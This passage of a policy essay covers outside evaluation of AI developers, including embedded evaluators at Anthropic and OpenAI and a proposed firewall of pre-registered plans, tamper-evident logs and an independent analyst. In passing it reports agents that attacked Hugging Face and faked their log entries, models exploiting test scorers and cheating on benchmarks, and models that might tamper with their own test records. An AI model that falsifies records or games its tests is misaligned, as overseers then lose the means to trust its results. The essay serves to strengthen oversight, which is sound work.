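| New York RAISE Act | No annual audit | No access through an audit | The company | Publication |
| White House accord | Yes, voluntarily | Not established | Not established | The company can choose |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring embedded evaluators into his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to its models, records or staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment.

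Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work directly. It also has a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, so Accenture has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess.

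By mid-October, Anthropic had also given a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes security experts who mostly welcomed the move, but one of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, warned that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". Six people who have to read a company's risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will leave a lot unread. METR and Redwood had the same problem during the Hugging Face investigation.

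OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16. The table shows the terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who pays | Can it publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's; details were unsettled in October | Anthropic | Not established |
| METR, at Anthropic | Employee-level access | Not established | Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish |
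| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Not established | Yes, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, logs and monitoring records from one large training run | Not established | Not established |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected tests, many logs, the models' raw reasoning and safety cases | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Yes, except on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
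| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not established | It plans to publish; terms not established |

Transluce comes closest to being able to reanalyse OpenAI's results. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff are to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception, with logs from past training and evaluation runs. If those logs include disputed runs, Transluce could recount them under a different rule. It can also ask for more material. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Readers would know about a gap like the one in the first sets of Hugging Face logs.

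METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Goodfire's appointment is different because its work is closer to helping the producing team than to checking it, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, and the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi says this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

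### How far the access falls short

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI employees whom the company hasn't approved in advance can contact Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them.

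This restriction could matter more than the limits on documents. Anthropic's staff told METR about the unanswered question in the Opus 4.6 survey. Outsiders who can speak only to approved staff are less likely to meet the one person who knows about a problem.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also has reasonable grounds for some limits, because the assessors will see unreleased models and training methods that a rival would like to copy, and may later work for another developer.

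The dispute sharpened because OpenAI had fired three employees while preparing the agreements. The company said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

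### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as October 5. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. METR is presumably in the first group. If Faculty, which Anthropic pays, is in the second, it would also need Anthropic's permission to publish.

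OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

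These terms are better than the veto Anthropic held over METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report. They don't fully solve the problem, because an outsider may need information that a company considers a trade secret in order to judge a risk. OpenAI could redact a test's design for good commercial reasons and leave readers unable to tell whether the test was sound.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and can set different terms for each assessor. That description is fair, but it doesn't justify dismissing the findings in advance, since a sponsor also chooses and pays the independent statistician in most drug trials. The bigger difference is that the trial statistician receives all the interim data, while OpenAI's assessors receive what the company has agreed to show them.

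One part of Transluce's agreement does resemble the trial arrangement. OpenAI can request redactions in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, including findings about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The committee will therefore have a source of evidence besides the executives whose decisions it reviews.

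The four assessments cover how OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Their announced scope doesn't include the Capabilities Report that goes to the Safety Advisory Group. Zvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The Illinois auditors will have to check compliance with those policies from 2028. But unless OpenAI's framework has a rule on counting disputed runs, they could approve the procedure without recounting any tests.

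## What could a firewall at an AI developer look like?

In a drug trial, the firewall keeps the sponsor from seeing the interim results. A firewall at an AI developer could instead let the company see all its results but prevent anyone with a stake in the release from editing what the review body reads.

### What carries over from trials

Most AI evaluations have no treatment groups to keep secret, and the developer needs the results to fix its model. If a test shows that the model can take over a hospital's computers, the engineers who build its safeguards need to know that day.

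AI tests are also easier to repeat than clinical trials. Researchers can't restart a trial and give the same patients the other treatment, but an evaluator can often rerun a hacking test with a better prompt. A review body could therefore have the power to require that a test be rerun, which monitoring committees for clinical trials lack.

Other differences make the job harder. A drug trial can take years, whereas major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to a figure cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Unlike a drug, an AI model may also be able to tamper with the records of its own tests. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked entries in their logs, so the records have to be out of reach of the model as well as the team that produces the results.

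The main exception to letting the developer see everything is held-out tests, whose questions the developer doesn't see. If its staff had the questions, they could train the model on them, on purpose or by accident. A model trained to refuse those particular questions would look safe but might still help with similar ones.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an outside auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. They suggest adding marker data to the test so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on the test. Anthropic and AISI have also tried a hardware-based system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though so far only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

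A developer still has to learn about a danger that a held-out test uncovers. The evaluator could keep the test tasks secret but report, for example, that the model can move from one machine to the rest of a company's network.

### The design in outline

The design below combines trial practice with proposals for auditing AI companies, and adds new parts, which the table marks as "own synthesis". The combination is untested. The examples use the invented hacking test with 30 legitimate successes, 50 failures, 10 crashed runs, 10 exploits of the scorer and a threshold of 35%.

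| Part of the design | What it does in the invented test | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before the run | Settles how to count the 20 disputed runs | Trials and AI auditing proposals |
| Automatic logs in locked storage | Keeps crashed runs and earlier rounds on record | AI auditing proposals and OpenAI's guidelines; the numbered register is own synthesis |
| Reporting analyst outside the launch team | Gives the counting to someone with no release date to meet | Trials |
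| Fixed report form | Shows each exclusion and its effect on the score | AI auditing proposals for listing exclusions; the form itself is own synthesis |
| Separate comment from the producing team | Lets the team explain the crashes without changing the count | AI auditing proposals; the separate document is own synthesis |
| Right to query logs and order reruns | Lets the judges check the disputed runs and try a better prompt | Trials for queries; the right to order reruns is own synthesis |
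| Record of every change to a draft | Shows who removed a sentence about the exploits | Own synthesis |

### A plan fixed before the run

Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, the measures and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results. Scientists in many fields already do this. The review body and the reporting analyst would each keep a dated copy of the plan.

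The plan for the hacking test would specify the model version, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and how to handle the disputed runs. The team could repeat crashed runs until each one finishes, which is better than any rule for counting them as failures or leaving them out. But somebody has to check the cause of each crash first. If the model crashed the server by flooding it with traffic, the crash is a result and should stay in the count.

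The plan should also set in advance how long the team can search for good prompts, so that the team can't stop searching when its score is just below the threshold. For example, the team could spend two weeks improving its prompts on practice tasks, then run the final test once on tasks it hasn't used.

Because no plan can cover everything, the team should be free to depart from it if the report discloses the departure and gives the result both with and without it. The plan needs to apply only to tests that help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured attempts to make a model misbehave essential for finding new kinds of failure, and a plan would hinder such attempts.

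### Logs that the producing team can't change

The testing software would send each log straight to storage that the producing team can read but not alter. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines already recommend write-once storage for transcripts of agents' work.

A hash chain would let outsiders check whether anyone had changed the logs after they were written. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different code. If each log includes the hash of the log before it, someone who alters the log of run 37 also has to alter every later log to hide the change. If the system also sends the newest hash to the review body every evening, altering the later logs won't hide the change, because the altered chain won't match the hashes the review body holds.

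The chain proves that the stored logs are unchanged, but not that the team logged every run. A team could run the test outside the system, dislike the result and run it again inside. To make this harder, the software could require a number from a central register before starting each test. If the register lists runs 1 to 160 and the report covers only the last 100, the review body can ask about the first 60.

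Someone could still start a test without the official software. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how a company uses its computing power, which could reveal large undisclosed runs. They say this is technically hard and that less thorough audits would have to trust the company's figures. A hacking test would be easy to miss because it uses so much less computing power than training a model.

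The log should also record a hash of the model's weights. The analyst can then confirm that the team tested the version the company plans to release, which the model's name alone doesn't show.

If a run's log is missing, the analyst should count the run as a success for the model instead of leaving it out. This applies the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who say auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields. In the invented test, if the logs of the 10 crashed runs had disappeared, the score would rise from 30% to 40%, above the threshold. That may overstate the danger, but it gives the company a strong reason to keep its logs.

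### An analyst outside the launch team

The producing team would still run the test, because it knows the model and is best placed to get good performance from it. The reporting analyst would work out the results from the logs and write the evaluation report. The analyst shouldn't report to anyone responsible for the release or receive a bonus that depends on it. Both the analyst and the team could see the logs as soon as they arrived.

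Lost expertise is the most serious drawback of this arrangement, as it is in trials. An analyst who didn't build the practice systems might treat ten harmless crashes as suspicious. The analyst could learn the test by helping to write the plan, watching a practice run and asking the team questions. The team should answer in writing, so that the review body can see which parts of the report rest on its answers.

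Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have improved where rules require the lead auditor to sign the findings. The analyst could sign the evaluation report for the same reason.

Urgent warnings have to bypass the analyst, or they could fail to reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Anyone who sees a model escape from a test should be able to alert the security team and the review body directly, and the analyst can add the details to the report afterwards.

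### A report form that shows what is missing

The report form would have the same fields every time, so a writer who left out the crashes would leave a visible blank. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor excluded and why, including cases where the company denied access. An evaluation report could likewise list each excluded run and the reason for excluding it.

Suppose the team repeats the 10 crashed runs as planned and the model succeeds in 4 of them. There are now 34 legitimate successes in 100 finished runs. The completed form might look like this:

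| Entry | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Runs in the register | 170: 60 with an earlier prompt, 100 in the final test, 10 repeats |
| Runs left out, and why | 10 crashes, all traced to a fault in the testing software and repeated |
| Score under the plan | 34 of 100, or 34% (95% confidence interval about 25% to 44%) |
| Score without the 10 exploits | 34 of 90, or 37.8% |
| Score with exploits as successes | 44 of 100, or 44% |
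| Score in the earlier round | 12 of 60, or 20% |
| Departures from the plan | None |
| What the analyst couldn't check | Whether more time would have raised the score |
| When the result stops applying | A new scaffold, new tools or further training |

The score under the plan is still below 35%. But the review body can see that the margin is one point, that the answer depends on ten exploits, and that a better prompt had already raised the score from 20% to 34%. It would have good reason to ask whether a third prompt might raise the score further.

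The last entry is there because evaluation results go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions they depend on and to expire when those conditions change.

People can start to fill in a form without thinking. This form's entries are mostly numbers that someone else could check against the register, which makes careless answers easier to catch. The form also needs a space for anything odd the analyst noticed that the other entries don't cover.

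### The team's comment and the history of the draft

The producing team will often disagree with the analyst and will sometimes be right. Brundage and colleagues say companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft audit and add missing context, and that the final record should include their responses where appropriate. In this design, the team would write a separate comment of a page or two, which the analyst couldn't edit.

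In the comment, the team might argue that all ten exploits used the same misplaced file and therefore show little hacking skill. A review body could find this convincing, but it would know that the argument came from the people who built the model, and the analyst's figures would not change. If the team pointed out a real mistake, such as a run counted twice, the analyst would correct the report and note the correction.

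The system would save every version of the draft, along with who asked for each change and why. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework already requires something similar for the company's computer systems, where every modification must be authorised, documented and approved. Doing the same for evaluation reports would need little new technology.

This history would have helped with Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. A reader with the drafts could have seen what happened to the five higher answers and asked who decided to stop counting them.

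People can keep requests for changes out of a drafting record by making them in conversation. An analyst who knows that others will read the first draft may also write it more timidly. Requiring analysts to write down spoken requests would help with the first problem, but only if they are willing to annoy colleagues.

### How many logs does somebody have to read?

The review body could ask the analyst any question about the logs, such as how often the model gave up early. It could also have someone read a random sample of the logs. The size of that sample depends on how rare the behaviour is.

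Let p be the share of logs that contain the behaviour. The chance that one randomly drawn log doesn't contain it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n logs contains it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If the behaviour occurs in 1% of logs, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the reader needs 299 logs. If it occurs in 0.1%, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the reader needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answers.

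The next table adds the reading time for logs of 10,000 words, at 250 words a minute and eight hours a day. The 4.8% and 0.3% rows use the cheating rates CAISI found on its internal benchmark and on Cybench.

| Share of logs with the behaviour | Logs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Working days for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 61 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 |

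Five people could read 299 logs in a week, which seems reasonable for a decision about a dangerous ability. Reading 2,995 would take them ten weeks, which is most of the time between two major releases.

The formula assumes that the reader draws each log at random and independently, from a complete set, and recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If any of these assumptions is false, the real chance can be much lower:

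- **The reader misses things.** A reader who notices the behaviour only half the time needs 598 logs instead of 299.
- **The behaviour is concentrated in a few tasks.** Suppose the model cheats on every attempt at 1% of the tasks and never on the others. Someone who picks 30 tasks at random from a large set and reads ten logs of each has read 300 logs, but has only a 26% chance of seeing any cheating. Drawing logs from across all the tasks avoids this.
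- **Somebody else picks the logs.** OpenAI's first selection for the Hugging Face investigators came from a search for signs of the break-in, so the formula says nothing about what else those logs might have missed. The analyst should draw the sample, and only after the logs are in locked storage.

The formula also assumes a very large collection of logs. In a small one, each log the reader rules out makes the remaining ones more likely to contain the behaviour, which reduces the number needed. If 10 logs in a collection of 1,000 contain the behaviour, the reader needs to read 258. If only one log in a collection of 100 contains it, the reader needs to read 95, so reading all 100 adds little work.

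Finding no instance of a behaviour in 299 logs means that a rate of 1% or more is unlikely, but the behaviour could still happen less often. For a model doing a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 cases daily. Reading a sample is therefore a good way to catch problems common enough to distort a score, but much less useful for ruling out rare disasters.

### Models that read the logs

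The analyst will need models to search most of the logs. The developer's own model may be the strongest available, but it could share the tested model's blind spots.

The analyst could use another company's model as a second reader of the logs. Sending a rival the logs of an unreleased model is a security risk, so the developer could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers. That model would probably be weaker, but it could still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the first reader.

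An analyst can also use the sampling arithmetic to check the reading model. Suppose a test produces 6,390 logs, as AISI's study did, and the model flags 390 of them. The analyst reads all 390, plus a random 299 of the 6,000 that the model cleared. If none of the 299 contains cheating, the model has probably missed cheating in less than 1% of the cleared logs, which could still be almost 60 logs. This takes far less time than reading every log, and it tests the model on the current logs instead of relying on last year's results.

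### Reruns and the release date

Logs can't show how the model would have performed with a better prompt, so the review body needs the right to order new runs. In the hypothetical test, it could order another 100 attempts with twice the time limit.

Someone outside the producing team should do at least some of these reruns. Brundage and colleagues include such reruns in the second of their four levels of audit, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. They think an audit at that level could reveal that a company had picked out its most favourable results.

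All of this takes time, and a company that expects a rival to release a model next week won't want to wait. Some of the delay is avoidable. The analyst can start on the first day of testing, because the developer doesn't have to keep the results secret from anyone. The analyst can also write the counting programs beforehand and test them on made-up logs, much as statisticians use dummy treatment codes in trials. The review body could have a fixed period, such as ten working days, to ask questions and order reruns.

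The rules also need to specify what happens if the review is unfinished at the deadline. If the release goes ahead by default, the producing team gains by answering slowly. The team has a reason to answer quickly if the company must instead treat the model as having reached the threshold until the review is finished. This could delay a harmless model, but the company could still release it once the stronger safeguards were in place.

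Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can process a report urgently if a severe risk develops quickly. A firewall should keep a fast route like this for restricting a model, but not for releasing one.

### Dangerous and secret material

The log of a biology test may contain instructions that could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues point out that even the questions and answer key can be too sensitive to publish. Logs may also contain trade secrets.

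Other industries let outsiders see sensitive material under tight controls. When two companies plan to merge, a "clean team" may study confidential information in an isolated computer system, and its members stay out of decisions in which they could misuse what they learned. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for people who audit AI companies, with several tiers of access and limits on how long auditors can view material and how much of it they can retrieve.

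Two or three people with biology training might read the dangerous logs on the company's premises, while the rest of the review body sees the scores and a description of the failures. At least one member of the review body should be able to open the full logs, because otherwise the company could hide an awkward result by classifying it as hazardous.

### Three places for the analyst

A developer could put the reporting analyst in a separate internal unit, hire an outside organisation, or accept a public body's appointee or an evaluator embedded in the company. The steps above would work with any of these arrangements, but the likely failures differ.

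#### A separate unit inside the company

Many large companies have an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company manages its risks properly. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should have one too. The team is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, so the board has a source of information besides the executives. Schuett adds that the team could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

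Internal auditors normally check other people's work. Schuett describes a common model in which one group builds and runs the product, a second group supports and challenges the first, and internal audit stays out of daily operations so that it can assess both. If internal auditors wrote every evaluation report, nobody inside the company could check those reports independently. The analyst would fit better in a separate unit, and internal audit could check once or twice a year whether that unit followed its rules.

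An inside analyst can read hazardous logs without the logs leaving the company, and can ask an engineer about a crash in person. But the same chief executive may control both the analyst's budget and the release date. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit function, and that its benefits depend on how able its staff are. He cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

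Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough, on its own, to give outsiders credible assurance. That objection is fair if the aim is to convince the public, but an inside analyst who answers to the board would still give the company's own judges a better report than the launch team would.

Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor on the company's staff brings in outside specialists and can decide which of them see the most sensitive material. Their paper draws on auditing standards and earlier research, so it lays out the options but can't show which works best at an AI company.

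#### A contracted outside body

An outside organisation can refuse to sign a misleading report, and the developer can't fire its staff for refusing. If it works with several developers, it may also notice when one of them counts exploits in an unusual way.

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for outside audits. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, which takes months, auditors sample testing logs, interview staff and repeat some evaluations. The third takes several years and gives auditors the authority to examine anything. The fourth is meant to detect a company actively trying to deceive them, partly through tamper-evident logging across its computer systems.

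A reporting analyst would need at least the log access given at the second audit level, and all the logs of the relevant test rather than samples. By one very uncertain estimate, an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million a year at the top two. Even $1 million is a tiny share of revenue for any developer large enough to need the Illinois audit.

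The shortage of people is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. By the paper's estimate, only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI in January 2026. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. These organisations couldn't keep up if every developer wanted an outsider to write every evaluation report. Academic researchers could do some of the work after extra training, as the paper suggests. A developer could also use outsiders only for tests where the score is close to a threshold.

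The other weakness is that the outsider usually depends on the company it judges, both for its fee and for access to the next model. Financial auditors often face limits on how much of their income can come from one client, typically 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet such limits, because there are so few developers. A firm that earned all its income in equal shares from six developers would get almost 17% from each.

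The paper suggests several other ways to pay for audits, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers. An insurer that covers the developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it should want an accurate report. But some insurers have excluded harm from AI altogether, so they would not have this incentive. The paper doesn't recommend a particular method, because there is little evidence on any of them. Several of its authors work for organisations that would do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may have an interest in its argument that the industry needs more auditing.

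An outside analyst may also need protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest models if a developer can sue them over an honest finding. In clinical trials, Ellenberg reports growing concern about committee members' liability. She thinks members would do better to buy their own insurance than to rely on the drug company's lawyers, whose first duty is to the company.

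#### An embedded or publicly appointed evaluator

An embedded evaluator can learn how the company works and hear about problems that never get logged. With full access, they could write the evaluation report nearly as fast as an employee. But embedded evaluators become familiar with the people they judge. The company also still decides whom to let in under the agreements that developers announced in autumn 2026.

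A public body could choose the evaluator instead. Ellenberg discussed a similar proposal for trials, in which an independent public body would select the members of monitoring committees. She doubted that one organisation could find suitable experts for every trial in the drug industry. She suggested that the FDA could instead review the company's choices and reject anyone with a conflict of interest, though this would take substantial resources.

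Her objection is weaker for AI, because only a dozen or so companies had published policies of this kind when METR counted them. An agency could realistically appoint an analyst for each one, but it would have difficulty finding people who understand the tests and neither work for a developer nor hope to. A veto might be better, since the company would look for candidates and the agency would only have to reject bad ones.

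Public appointment wouldn't remove all pressure. A government that wants its national AI companies to stay ahead could pressure an evaluator, much as the government institute that funded the Women's Health Initiative pressured the study's monitoring committee.

| | Separate internal unit | Contracted outside body | Embedded or publicly appointed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the tests | High | Lower at first | Grows with time inside |
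| Speed | Fastest | Slowest | Fast once inside |
| Hazardous logs | Stay in the company | Need a secure room or system | Can stay in the company |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company | The company, a public fund or the evaluator's own organisation |
| Supply of people | Company can hire and train | Very small | Very small |
| Most likely failure | Management captures the unit | Evaluator fears losing the client | Evaluator grows too close, or the government applies pressure |

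#### Combining them

The three placements can be combined as checks on one another. An internal unit could write every report, since only it has the staff and speed. An outside body could then redo a random selection of the reports from the original logs. If it redid one report in five, chosen only after the internal analyst had signed, and the company had slanted three reports, there would be about a 49% chance that the outside body redid at least one of them. It might still miss the slant, but the analyst would have to write each report as if someone would check it.

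An outside or publicly appointed analyst should write the report from the start when a model is close to the highest threshold. One check in five isn't enough for these models, because the company has the most to lose from the result and a mistake could do the most harm.

Large developers could set up the internal part within a few months. The plan, the report form, the separate comment and the history of drafts need almost no new technology, and a company could try them on its next model before deciding where the analyst should work. Even if the launch team kept writing the reports for a while, the review body would at least learn about the 20 disputed runs.
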